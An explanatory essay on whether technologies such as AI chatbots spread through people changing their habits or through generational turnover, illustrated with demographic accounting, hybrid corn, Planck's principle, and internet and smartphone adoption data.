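# Does AI spread because people change their habits or because new generations replace old ones?

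## Two ways a technology can spread through a population

Social scientists call the spread of a new technology through a population diffusion. It can happen because people who have lived without the technology adopt it, or because people who grew up with it replace those who did not. An office can go from typewriters to computers because its typists learn the new machines, or because they retire and their successors have never used anything else.

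Most surveys report only the share of people who use a technology, which doesn't show whether people changed their habits or a new generation replaced an old one. Forecasts depend heavily on the difference, because a person can change a habit in a week, while replacing a generation takes decades. Two people could agree completely about how good artificial intelligence is and still disagree about when it will be in general use. Someone who expects that within a few years is assuming that adults who managed without it will start using it, while someone who expects it only once today's schoolchildren have grown up is assuming that most of those adults won't.

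In individual switching, the use of a technology changes because people already in the population start or stop using it. In generational turnover, it changes because the people entering the population have different habits from the people leaving it. Demographers call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is the group of people who were born, or entered the workforce, in the same years. Sometimes a company or employer changes a product and its users switch without choosing to, as when a bank shuts its branches and customers have to use the app. This supplier-led switching still counts as switching because the same people are in the population before and after.

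The classic statement of the case for turnover is *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder, 1985), first published in 1965. In it, the American demographer Norman Ryder described a "demographic metabolism" through which a society outlives its members. Each year's birth cohort has different schooling, friends and historical experience, which gives the society a chance to change. Ryder also observed that young adults are prominent in technological change, but this fits either route. A 25-year-old who picks up a new tool was already in the adult population, so her change counts as switching rather than turnover, even though she is young.

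It also matters what "using" a technology means. First use is whether a person has ever used it, or now uses it, at all. Depth of use is how often, and for how many tasks, a person relies on it. Reorganisation of work is a change in who does what because the technology exists. If all ten accountants at a firm have tried a chatbot and two rely on it every day, but the partners still hand out and check the work as before, first use is 100% and daily use is 20%, but work has not been reorganised. Each of these may also spread by a different route. Trying a chatbot takes minutes, so anyone can switch, but reorganised work may call for skills that the present staff lack. Economists call the gap between the skills a new technology makes valuable and those existing workers have its skill specificity. Where this gap is large, the firm may end up waiting for new accountants.

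### Splitting the change exactly

Researchers can divide a rise in use exactly between the two routes by sorting the people present at either of two dates into three groups. Stayers are present at both dates. Leavers are present only at the earlier date, because they then die, retire or move away. Entrants are present only at the later date, because they have since come of age, started work or immigrated.

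Let S0 and S1 be the usage rates among stayers at the earlier and later dates, L0 the rate among leavers at the earlier date, and E1 the rate among entrants at the later date. Let d be the leavers' share of the earlier population and e the entrants' share of the later one. Overall usage at each date is a weighted average:

earlier usage = (1 − d) × S0 + d × L0 = S0 − d(S0 − L0)

later usage = (1 − e) × S1 + e × E1 = S1 + e(E1 − S1)

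Subtracting the first line from the second gives

change in usage = (S1 − S0) + e(E1 − S1) + d(S0 − L0)

The first term is switching. The second and third are entry and exit, which together make up turnover. Entry is positive when newcomers use the technology more than stayers do, and exit is positive when the people who left had used it less than the stayers had. These definitions don't depend on a theory of why people adopt a technology.

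An invented town of 1,000 adults, observed ten years apart, shows how it works.

| Group | People | Users at the earlier date | Users at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 800 | 200 (25%) | 400 (50%) |
| Leavers | 200 | 10 (5%) | gone |
| Entrants | 200 | not yet there | 180 (90%) |
| Whole town | 1,000 at each date | 210 (21%) | 580 (58%) |

Usage rose by 37 percentage points. Switching accounted for 50 − 25 = 25 of them. Turnover accounted for the other 12, with entry contributing 0.2 × (90 − 50) = 8 and exit 0.2 × (25 − 5) = 4. The effect of exit is easy to overlook. It raised the town's usage because people who hardly used the technology were no longer in town.

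Economists use the same identity for firms. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) applies it to productivity in Slovenian manufacturing, with surviving, new and closed firms in place of stayers, entrants and leavers. The identity works for any average, including hours of use per week and the share of people who have ever logged in. Firms may be the better unit for studying reorganised work, because new firms that start out organised around a technology can replace old ones without anyone having to retire.

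Melitz and Polanec also explain why entrants and leavers should be compared with stayers at the same date. An older method, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, measures every group against the overall average at the earlier date. In the invented town, that would cut switching from 25 points to 20 and raise turnover from 12 to 17, although the same people are doing the same things. Suppose instead that stayers and leavers were both at 20% at the earlier date, and that stayers and entrants are both at 50% at the later one. Replacing people has then made no difference, and turnover is zero under the identity above. The older method still attributes part of the rise to entrants, because it compares their later rate with the earlier average. In the Slovenian data, where productivity grew by 40 to 50% between 1995 and 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that the bias from entry and exit came to as much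 as 10 percentage points of growth.

The identity's answer depends on the gap between the two dates. If someone turns 18 as a non-user and signs up at 25, a ten-year comparison spanning both events treats her as an entrant and counts her adoption as turnover. In a chain of one-year comparisons, she enters as a non-user and switches seven years later, so her adoption counts as a change of habit. Longer intervals therefore attribute more adoption to turnover, and two studies with different intervals can disagree without either being wrong.

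Researchers seldom interview the same people twice, but they often put the same question to a new sample every year or two. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh showed how to use such data to separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of population turnover. In *Where does social change come from?* (1992), he complained that discussions of public opinion tend to assume the first explanation and ignore the possibility that the public itself has changed. He applied his method to American attitudes about gender roles between 1972 and 1988, using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Both individual change and turnover contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. The contribution of turnover was steady, while that of individual change was erratic from one survey to the next.

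In an earlier study, *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, the sociologist James Davis compared American tolerance of communists and atheists in 1954 with tolerance in 1972–73. Tolerant answers had risen by about 23 points. He attributed about 5 of those points to cohort replacement itself and about 4 more to the longer schooling of later cohorts. Both examples concern opinions, which cost nothing to hold and which no company is trying to sell, so their proportions may not carry over to technology. Firebaugh's contrast between a steady component and an erratic one probably does carry over, because cohort turnover depends on births and deaths.

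### How fast turnover can go

Suppose that every entrant uses a technology from the first day and that no existing adult ever does. Then S0, S1 and L0 are all zero, E1 is 100%, and the identity reduces to usage = e, the share of the population that has arrived since the start. If ages are spread evenly from 18 to 78, a sixtieth of adults arrives each year, so usage rises linearly to 17% after ten years and 50% after 30. In a workforce where everyone has a 43-year career, usage reaches 50% after a little over 21 years. These are the best cases for turnover acting alone. If only 60% of entrants adopt, usage among adults takes 50 years to reach 50%.

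Real populations are lumpier than this, but the United States comes surprisingly close. Life expectancy at birth was 79 years in 2024, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) put the number of 17-year-olds in mid-2024 at 4.54 million, which is roughly how many people turned 18 over the following year. The adult population was 269.8 million in mid-2025, on figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026), so new adults amount to about 1.7% of the total each year, almost exactly a sixtieth. (The flow of new voters is a little smaller, at around 4.2 million a year. Stetkiewicz and Searles, in *49 Million Young People Will Be Eligible to Vote*, estimated that close to 8.5 million young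 people would age into the electorate between the 2024 and 2026 elections.)

*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3.09 million deaths in 2025, about 3.06 million of them among adults, or 1.1% of the adult population. More people join the adult population than die, so newcomers reduce the share of people with old habits faster than deaths do.

The age tables also provide a direct check on the 30-year figure. In mid-2024, 135.8 million of the country's 267.0 million adults were under 48 and so had turned 18 within the previous 30 years. If all of them had adopted a habit when they turned 18, and nobody older had, 51% of adults would have had it by 2024.

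Switching has no such limit. Its pace depends on the switching rate, the share of current non-users who become users in a year. In a fixed population, half of people have adopted after 13.5 years at a rate of 5%, after 6.6 years at 10%, and after just over three years at 20%. Switching would be as slow as turnover, which takes 30 years to reach half, at a rate of about 2.3%. As the rate rises above that, turnover soon adds little. If non-users switch at 10% a year and every new adult also adopts, half the population has adopted after 5.6 years, one year sooner than with switching alone.

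OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought the current kind of AI to the general public, in November 2022. Americans who have turned 18 since then make up about 7% of adults. If chatbots had spread only through new generations replacing old ones, use among American adults could not be much above 7% at the end of 2026.

The limit depends on the population. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, pointed to schools, where the students change quickly but their average age hardly moves. A four-year college replaces half its students in two years. Occupations with high turnover also replace their workers faster than a 43-year career would suggest, though the people who leave take their habits to other jobs.

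### Why an age gap on one date proves little

A large difference in use between young and old people doesn't show that a technology is spreading by generational replacement, though commentators often take it as a sign of this. Suppose that two years after an app launches, 60% of adults under 48 use it, compared with 20% of those aged 48 or over. If adult ages are spread evenly from 18 to 78, each group is half the adult population, so 40% of adults use the app.

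Only a thirtieth of those adults have turned 18 since the launch. If they use the app at the same 60% rate as other young people, the rate among stayers must be 39.3%. Entry then contributes a thirtieth of the difference between 60 and 39.3, which is 0.7 points. Exit contributes nothing, because nobody used the app at the start. Switching accounts for the remaining 39.3 of the 40 points. The 40-point gap between young and old arose with almost no turnover, because the young switched faster.

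The age gap is also consistent with three different futures. The older half may catch up within a few years. They may never catch up, in which case use will rise slowly as younger generations replace them. Or young people may drop the app as they age, while new young people take it up and later drop it too, and use will stay at 40%. Surveys of AI chatbots also find higher use among younger adults, which could lead to any of the same three outcomes.

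Davis compared ageing to climbing a ladder, where people move up fixed rungs. Cohort replacement is more like an escalator, where people stand still and the steps carry them up. He argued that ageing can shift a population's average only if the population is getting older or younger. The average age of respondents to the General Social Survey barely changed between 1972 and 2008. The survey year had a correlation of 0.025 with respondents' age and 0.507 with their date of birth. Over such a period, a habit might vary greatly with age without its overall level changing.

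### Age, date and birth year

Any table of usage by age and year combines three kinds of effect. Age effects come from how old people are, period effects from the date of measurement, and cohort effects from when people were born. The sizes of these effects are hard to separate because a person's age is the date minus the birth year, so any two of these determine the third. For example, nobody can compare two people of the same age on the same date who were born in different years.

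Suppose repeated surveys show that usage rises by 2 points a year within each birth cohort, and that usage among 30-year-olds (or 50-year-olds) is 3 points higher each year than the year before. The following three explanations all fit those surveys perfectly.

| Explanation | Growing a year older | Each calendar year | Being born a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | +2 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +3 | no effect |
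| C | +2 | no effect | +3 |

In every row, the first two effects add up to 2 and the last two add up to 3. The data can determine only these sums, and more respondents would not change that. All three explanations also predict the same age gap on any single date, with usage one point lower for each extra year of age.

The accounting identity still holds under all three explanations. Usage rises by 3 points a year, with stayers supplying 2 and turnover 1. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If the cause of the calendar effect ends, such as a marketing campaign or a run of price cuts, growth stops under B but continues at 3 points a year under C, for as long as new cohorts keep arriving with the same advantage over their elders.

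So a researcher who wants to estimate the effects separately has to bring in an assumption from outside the data, and should state it. *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo, 2021) splits the movement of workers out of farming into changes within and between cohorts. To do this, it assumes that ageing has the same effect across the first few years of working life. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studies who remained off the internet, and reports a range of estimates rather than a single one. Among other constraints, Zhang and Ma required that growing older make people more likely to be offline. They did this partly because the standard statistical model for separating these effects relies on an unstated assumption of its own, and can pull the estimated cohort trend towards zero.

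Davis tried a simpler approach, estimating only how much larger the cohort effect is than the age effect. Across 178 survey items, he judged cohort replacement to be by far the strongest driver of change. But he acknowledged that his method provides no information about period effects, which we would expect to see when people of all ages take up a new technology together.

Another option is a panel, a survey that goes back to the same people. A panel measures S0 and S1 for the actual stayers, and once some members have died or retired, the researcher can get L0 from their earlier answers. It also separates starting from stopping. If 30 of 100 people use something at each date, they may be the same 30, or all 30 may have quit while another 30 began. Two separate samples of the public would look identical in both cases, so only the panel measures the switching rate directly. Its weakness is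 that people who tire of answering questions disappear from the data, much as people who die do.

Even a panel doesn't separate the effects of age and date, since everyone in it gets a year older every year. Suppose that everybody takes up some habit on turning 30 and keeps it for life, with adult ages again spread evenly from 18 to 78. Usage then stays at 80%. Yet over ten years the identity yields 20 points of switching, because some of the stayers have passed 30. Entry subtracts 16 points, because the newcomers are all under 30, and exit subtracts the other 4. Young people who put off learning to drive may produce a similar pattern. A large switching term is evidence that a technology is spreading only if turnover isn't cancelling it out.

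In panel surveys, people's opinions have tended to change rather little. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* tested 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey's panels from 2006 to 2014. The results fit a model in which people settle early in life somewhat better than one in which they keep updating. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covered 609 items from seven surveys in five countries and found that change within individuals was common but generally small. If people treated new tools as they treat their opinions, much of the spread would come from new generations replacing old ones, and adoption would take decades. But people may take up tools more readily, because a tool can save them time or money and an opinion about, say, gender roles seldom does.

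## Hybrid corn and new scientific theories: what early studies found about age

Switching seed is a better guide to how people treat new tools than changing an opinion, because farmers pay for seed and hope to profit from it. Hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing inbred lines of maize, yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn on the same land with the same machinery. It spread quickly across the American Midwest in the 1930s, and much of the later research on diffusion builds on a study of two Iowa communities that adopted it.

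Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* describes how the sociologist Bryce Ryan had his assistant, Neal Gross, interview farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, Iowa, about hybrid corn seed. Farmers throughout the state had adopted the seed by 1942, about 13 years after it went on sale. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross considered this extremely rapid compared with the spread of many other scientifically approved farming practices. But some farmers had used the seed for ten years or more before others tried it, and Ryan and Gross wanted to know why.

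Farmers had some good reasons to wait. They were used to saving seed from their own harvest, but the offspring of hybrid plants yield less, so anyone who switched had to buy fresh seed every year. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) notes that buying seed was relatively expensive during the Depression. Farmers commonly knew about hybrids for several years before they planted any. They tended to hear about the seed first from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it.

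Farmers were careful even after they decided to try hybrid corn. According to the sociologist Everett Rogers, who retold the study in his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the typical farmer began with a small plot and took another three or four years to plant all his corn land with hybrids. Full use therefore came years after first use, even though farmers could see the results in their neighbors' fields.

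### Who changed their seed

Rogers also explained how Ryan and Gross arrived at their sample, which is very useful for separating switching from turnover. Gross interviewed 345 farmers. He and Ryan set aside 12 who farmed less than 20 acres and 74 who had started farming after hybrid seed began to spread. The remaining 259 are the stayers in the accounting identity, and all but two of them (more than 99%) switched to hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941.

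The 74 newcomers made up about 22% of the farmers with enough land, so if they alone had planted hybrids, use in 1941 would have been about 22% rather than nearly 100%. Among established farmers, use had reached 99%, so the newcomers could raise the overall figure by at most 0.2 percentage points. Farmers who left contributed nothing to the rise, so almost all of it came from established farmers switching to hybrids.

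Gross couldn't interview people who had given up farming, and the Depression drove many off the land. If those farmers were the most likely to refuse the new seed, the sample makes Iowans look more willing to adopt it than they were.

The pace of switching changed greatly. Rogers put adoption at 10% by 1933 and 40% by 1936, which implies the following average switching rates.

| Period | Farmers who had adopted by the end | Non-users who switched each year |
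|---|---|---|
| 1928–1933 | 10% | 2% |
| 1933–1936 | 40% | 13% |
| 1936–1941 | 99% | 58% |

For the first five years, hybrid corn spread about as slowly as a technology that only new generations adopt. A forecaster in 1933 who assumed that farmers would keep switching at the same rate would have predicted that half of them would use the seed by about 1961. More than half were using it soon after 1936. The early rate was a poor guide because most farmers were waiting to see how the seed did on other people's land, and once enough neighbours had tried it, they switched at almost the same time.

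Hybrid corn was also unusually easy to adopt. A farmer could plant it with the equipment and methods he already had, and he could try it on a few acres before committing the whole farm. The Iowa result shows that established adults can change a work habit within a few years, but not how they respond when a new technology makes their skills less valuable.

### Profit and the S-shaped curve

The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why some parts of the United States took up hybrid corn so much earlier and faster than others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the data for each state and for the smaller crop reporting districts:

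P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b sets how steeply it rises, and a moves the curve earlier or later. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, which is 4.4 years if b is 1 and 8.8 if b is 0.5. AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, a summary of the paper, gives R-squared values of 0.98 or more for the fitted curves, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

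Griliches could then examine separately why the curves differed in their starting dates, slopes and ceilings. He explained that some areas started late because breeders had not yet developed hybrids suited to them, or because seed producers had not yet moved in. He attributed these delays to how profitable each area was for the companies to enter. He attributed much of the difference in slopes and ceilings to how much farmers stood to gain by changing seed. A district full of eager young farmers could therefore start late if nobody was selling suitable seed there.

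Sociologists and economists later argued over whether neighbours or profits influenced farmers more. Both are reasons for an existing farmer to change his seed, so the answer doesn't affect how much of the spread came from farmers switching and how much from new farmers replacing old ones.

The curve's good fit doesn't show how much of the rise came from farmers switching to hybrids and how much from new farmers replacing old ones. If no established farmer ever changed his seed, but the share of new farmers starting out with hybrids rose gradually from zero to 100%, overall use would still trace a rough S, though it would take a working lifetime to reach the top. We can rule out turnover in Iowa because hybrid use rose too quickly and because Gross interviewed the people who had switched.

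Looking back, Griliches was not entirely happy with the logistic curve either, because in it use rises simply as time passes. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried an alternative in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability.

### Models without births or deaths

The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed another way of explaining the S-shape in 1969, for household goods such as televisions and clothes dryers. In his model, people adopt partly on their own initiative and partly because others already have. If F is the share of potential adopters who have adopted so far, then

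switching rate = p + qF

growth in F per year = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

The coefficient p measures adoption that doesn't depend on other users, and q measures imitation. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, which are fairly typical values for consumer goods, the switching rate starts at 3% a year, reaches 22% after 6.5 years, when half of the people have adopted, and approaches 41% towards the end. The switching rate among Iowa's farmers rose similarly but more sharply.

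If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve. Somebody then has to be using the technology at the start, because otherwise there is no one to imitate.

Both models describe a fixed population of potential adopters, in which nobody is born, retires or dies. All growth in them is switching by construction. A researcher who fits either one to real sales or survey data will therefore get a switching rate even if turnover did some of the work. It's easy to see how much this could matter by adding a term for turnover:

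growth in F per year = (p + qF) × (1 − F) + m × (E − F)

Here m is the share of the population replaced each year and E is the share of entrants who use the technology. For simplicity, this assumes that people who leave are as likely to use it as everyone else. If a sixtieth of the population is replaced each year, as among American adults, and all entrants are users, turnover adds 0.8 percentage points a year when F is 50%. Switching adds 11 points with the values of p and q above, so leaving turnover out makes little difference.

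Assuming a fixed population causes a larger error when switching is slow. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.03, switching adds only 1.25 points a year at the halfway mark, while turnover still adds 0.8, or about 40% of the growth. A fixed-population model would wrongly attribute that share to persuasion. The model can also underestimate persuasion if entrants start as non-users, as new farmers would if their fathers taught them to plant ordinary corn. Turnover then subtracts 0.8 points a year from what switching adds.

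Doshi (2025), in *Diffusion with generational cohorts*, studied a population that newcomers could enter, although the newcomers were television shows rather than people. He followed eight yearly cohorts of shows that premiered between 2006 and 2013 as they joined Twitter. The rate at which a new cohort joined depended on what earlier cohorts had done, and the overall pattern of diffusion changed from one cohort to the next.

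E in the equation above therefore depends partly on what the people already there are doing, and isn't a fixed trait of a generation. When one group switches, it can raise the share of the next group who start out as users. Doshi also concluded that a company whose technology nearly everyone uses still has to compete for each new cohort, because a rival can enter the market by winning that cohort over.

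It is less clear how far this applies to people. Television shows come and go much faster than workers do, and a new show's publicists may well have already run accounts for older shows. In that case, experienced people are making the decision for a new cohort of shows.

### Are early adopters young?

Rogers searched the diffusion literature for traits that distinguish early adopters from late ones and found that age was not a reliable one. Of some 228 studies of age, about half found no relationship with how early people adopted. Among the rest, some found that early adopters were younger and others found that they were older. Schooling, social status and the size of a person's farm or business were more consistently related to early adoption.

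This finding helps correct the idea that young people always adopt new things first, but it has limits. Much of the early research was on farmers, and older farmers often have more land and savings to risk on an experiment than younger ones, whereas trying an app requires neither. Counting studies also gives large and small surveys equal weight and doesn't measure how big the age differences were. Finally, the studies show who switches first, but they don't measure how much generational turnover contributes to the spread.

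### Planck's principle

The best-known statement of the case for generational turnover comes from the physicist Max Planck. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it, rather than by convincing those opponents. People usually shorten this to "science progresses one funeral at a time", and historians of science call it Planck's principle.

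Scientists are trained to change their minds when the evidence changes. If he was right that even they have to die before a better theory is accepted, we should expect few typists and accountants to change their habits.

Planck's own career is not a very good illustration. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, but by his own rough chronology, that work was generally accepted little more than ten years after his first failed attempts to win recognition. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading opponents, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade other physicists, was 14 years older.

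In 1978, the philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, systematically tested the principle by examining how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. Most of the scientists had accepted evolution by 1869, and among these, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it. The few who still had not accepted it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes research that tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists over the same decade and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted the theory.

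Planck was partly right, since the last holdouts tended to be old, but a theory can become dominant long before they die. If scientific careers last 43 years, less than a quarter of the profession turns over in ten years, which is far too little to explain how most of these scientists came to accept evolution.

Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, ran the same kind of test on a method rather than a theory. Cliometrics is the use of economic models and statistics to study history, and adopting it required traditional historians to do much more than change their minds. Scholars born later were more likely to accept it, a statistically significant difference. But year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, so age was a poor predictor of which side a scholar would take.

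Older geologists were the first to work on the assumption that the continents move. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Peter Messeri traced when 96 North American earth scientists began to do so. The few who had started by 1963 were, on average, 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who followed in 1964, the gap was 23 years. It narrowed and then reversed only from 1966, as new evidence from the sea floor and earthquakes persuaded many geologists. By the early 1970s the great majority had adopted plate tectonics.

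Messeri's explanation was professional risk. While colleagues still regard a theory as disreputable, a senior scientist with a secure position can safely support it, but a junior one may not be able to. Once the theory becomes respectable, that risk disappears and younger scientists adopt it faster. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory spread in a similar way in France. The first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier, and younger scientists took the lead only after 1785.

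Here too, an age gap measured on one date would have been a poor guide. A survey of geologists in 1964 would have found the new idea most popular among the old, and one several years later would have found the opposite. How early people accept a new idea seems to depend on how much being wrong would hurt them.

All of this evidence is biased because researchers have studied theories that scientists eventually accepted. If an older generation permanently blocked a good idea, these studies would not include it. Continental drift came close to being blocked in this way. Alfred Wegener's version met with fierce hostility in the 1920s, and most earth scientists rejected large movements of the continents until well into the 1960s. But his critics were not simply being stubborn, because Wegener had no convincing account of what moved the continents. When the evidence arrived, the critics who were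 still working changed their minds within a few years.

### Accepting an idea and working with it

Scientists can accept a theory without changing what they do in the laboratory, so *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* measured something closer to use. It traced new terms and concepts through the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, and papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so. In biomedicine, the first author usually does much of the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory.

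More recent evidence supports this. Cui and colleagues, in *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (2026), found that scientists rely increasingly on older ideas and references as their careers progress. According to Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, this holds across all fields, periods and levels of impact. Age therefore seems to affect which ideas scientists work with more than which ideas they will accept. But the success of mixed-age teams suggests that older scientists can take up new ideas through younger colleagues, so those ideas can spread before the older scientists retire.

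### Who may enter a field

Planck's principle also doesn't distinguish between two ways an established scientist might hold up a new idea. He might refuse to adopt it himself, or he might keep others from pursuing it, which can delay a whole field, including people who would otherwise have adopted it.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined what happens to a line of research when its leading figure dies. Of the 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States they considered, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. The researchers mapped 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent papers, using an algorithm that finds articles on similar topics. They compared these subfields with 31,142 others around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

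After a star died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about a tenth of the papers before the death, so the total rose by an estimated 5% or so, though this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The number of papers by non-co-authors that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by 38%.

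Azoulay and colleagues found that the growth came largely from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, but they were mostly not the new generation Planck described. Only 1.24% of the articles in these subfields came from authors publishing their first paper of any kind. Their arrival counts as entry within a subfield but as switching within science as a whole, because established researchers changed what they worked on.

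The new papers also addressed mainstream topics in the subfield, drew on more recent and unfamiliar sources, and generally did not overturn what the star had believed. This hardly fits the idea that a true theory gains acceptance only after its opponents die.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but by only about 4% after the deaths of the others. The stars could not have blocked many outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals.

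Surviving colleagues could also keep outsiders out of a field. The researchers looked at the more eminent stars and split their subfields by how many of the star's co-authors had served on those grant panels. Outsiders' papers rose by 14% in subfields where few co-authors had served, but there was no detectable rise where more had. This is only a correlation, and the second group was small, but it suggests that a star's death opens a field to outsiders mainly when nobody else is in a position to keep them out.

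These results show that a few people can have an effect far out of proportion to their number. When one scientist dies and dozens of others change direction, the accounting identity for science as a whole shows a lot of switching and almost no turnover, even though a death set off the switching. The same would be true of an office where everyone started using a new program after the one senior manager who had forbidden it left. The researchers cautioned against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and their 8.6% is an effect on the number of papers, not on how many people accept a theory.

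An upheaval can also open a field to newcomers without anyone leaving it. Bao and colleagues studied the switch to deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Deep learning took off after AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. They followed the 20-year careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had worked in machine learning in the previous decade.

Many scientists adapted at least partly, but those who had been most successful before, or who belonged to established teams, did so more slowly. Scientists who stuck closely to their earlier topics went on publishing more papers, but from 2013 their work tended to attract fewer citations. Lower-status researchers gained an opening while the old experts were still working, because the old experts' knowledge had lost much of its value. Supporters of the new methods also founded their own conference in 2013, the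 International Conference on Learning Representations, rather than waiting to take control of the old institutions. Within a few years it was one of the three most influential conferences in machine learning.

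## The internet and the smartphone

Farmers and scientists are small groups, each with particular reasons to adopt something new or hold back, but nearly every adult has had the chance to go online or buy a smartphone. Pollsters have tracked both technologies for most of the time each has existed. The longest American series is Pew Research Center's *Internet use by age*, which covers 2000 to 2026, and a companion Pew fact sheet adds the figures for all adults.

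| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 52% | 70% | 61% | 46% | 14% |
| 2004 | 63% | 77% | 75% | 61% | 24% |
| 2008 | 74% | 89% | 84% | 72% | 38% |
| 2012 | 83% | 96% | 91% | 79% | 54% |
| 2016 | 88% | 99% | 96% | 87% | 64% |
| 2019 | 90% | 100% | 97% | 88% | 73% |
| 2021 | 93% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 75% |
| 2023 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| 2026 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

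In 2000 the youngest adults were five times as likely to be online as the oldest, but by 2026 the gap had narrowed to ten points. The share of adults who were offline fell steadily, by 7 to 9% a year, from 48% in 2000 to 29% in 2006, 17% in 2012 and 10% in 2019. Among Iowa's farmers, by contrast, the switching rate rose from 2% to 58%. A forecaster in 2003 who extended the trend of the previous three years would have predicted that 87% of Americans would be online in 2019, three points below the actual figure.

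Smartphones spread faster. Ownership among all adults went from 35% in May 2011 to 56% two years later and 77% by the end of 2016, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). Ownership has been 91% since 2024.

| Year | All adults | Under 50 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35% | about 50% | – | about 10% |
| 2013 | 56% | – | – | 18% |
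| 2021 | 85% | 95–96% | 83% | 61% |
| 2026 | 91% | 97% | 91% | 79% |

One reason for the speed is that 83% of American adults already had a mobile phone of some kind in 2011. They would have replaced it eventually, and the replacement was increasingly likely to be a smartphone. Some may hardly have noticed the switch. In Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage*, 33% of mobile phone owners said their phone was a smartphone, but 42% counted as smartphone owners once interviewers also asked which operating system it ran.

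People aged 25 to 34 were ahead of the youngest adults in buying smartphones. In 2011, 58% of them owned one, the highest share of any age group, compared with 49% of people aged 18 to 24, according to figures from the same survey that the blog beSpacific reproduced. Income probably explains this, since about three quarters of the richest households had a smartphone and only about one in five of the poorest did.

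### How much turnover could have supplied

Polls of separate samples don't report the usage rates we need for the accounting identity, but we can estimate them by assuming, as before, that adult ages are spread evenly from 18 to 78. Under that assumption, the rates for each age bracket imply that 49% of adults were online in 2000 and 97% in 2026, close to the 52% and 97% that the pollsters measured.

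Under this assumption, 26 of the 60 single-year age groups in the adult population had been replaced by 2026. Use among people who stayed in the population rose from 63% to 95%, so switching accounted for about 31 percentage points of the overall increase. Entry accounted for 2 points and exit for 14. The same calculation for shorter periods, and for smartphones, gives the following results, in rounded percentage points.

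| | Rise | Switching | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, before 2000 | 52 | 49 | 3 |
| Internet, 2000–2012 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Internet, 2012–2019 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Internet, 2000–2026 | 48 | 31 | 16 |
| Smartphone, 2011–2026 | 56 | 46 | 10 |

The first row matters because half the country was already online when the polls started. Almost everyone who went online in the 1990s was already an adult. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, so at most 15% of the adults of 2000 had come of age since then. Even if 70% of this group were online, like other young adults, they can't have raised overall use by much more than 3 points.

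Turnover's share of the growth in internet use rose from well under a tenth before 2000 to about two fifths in the next 12 years and over half between 2012 and 2019. We should expect this once most willing adults have adopted. Fewer non-users were left to switch, and those still offline were mostly old, so their deaths raised the share of people online. The estimates probably exaggerate turnover a little, because they treat all deaths as happening at 78, while some people died at 50 or 60 and many of them were online.

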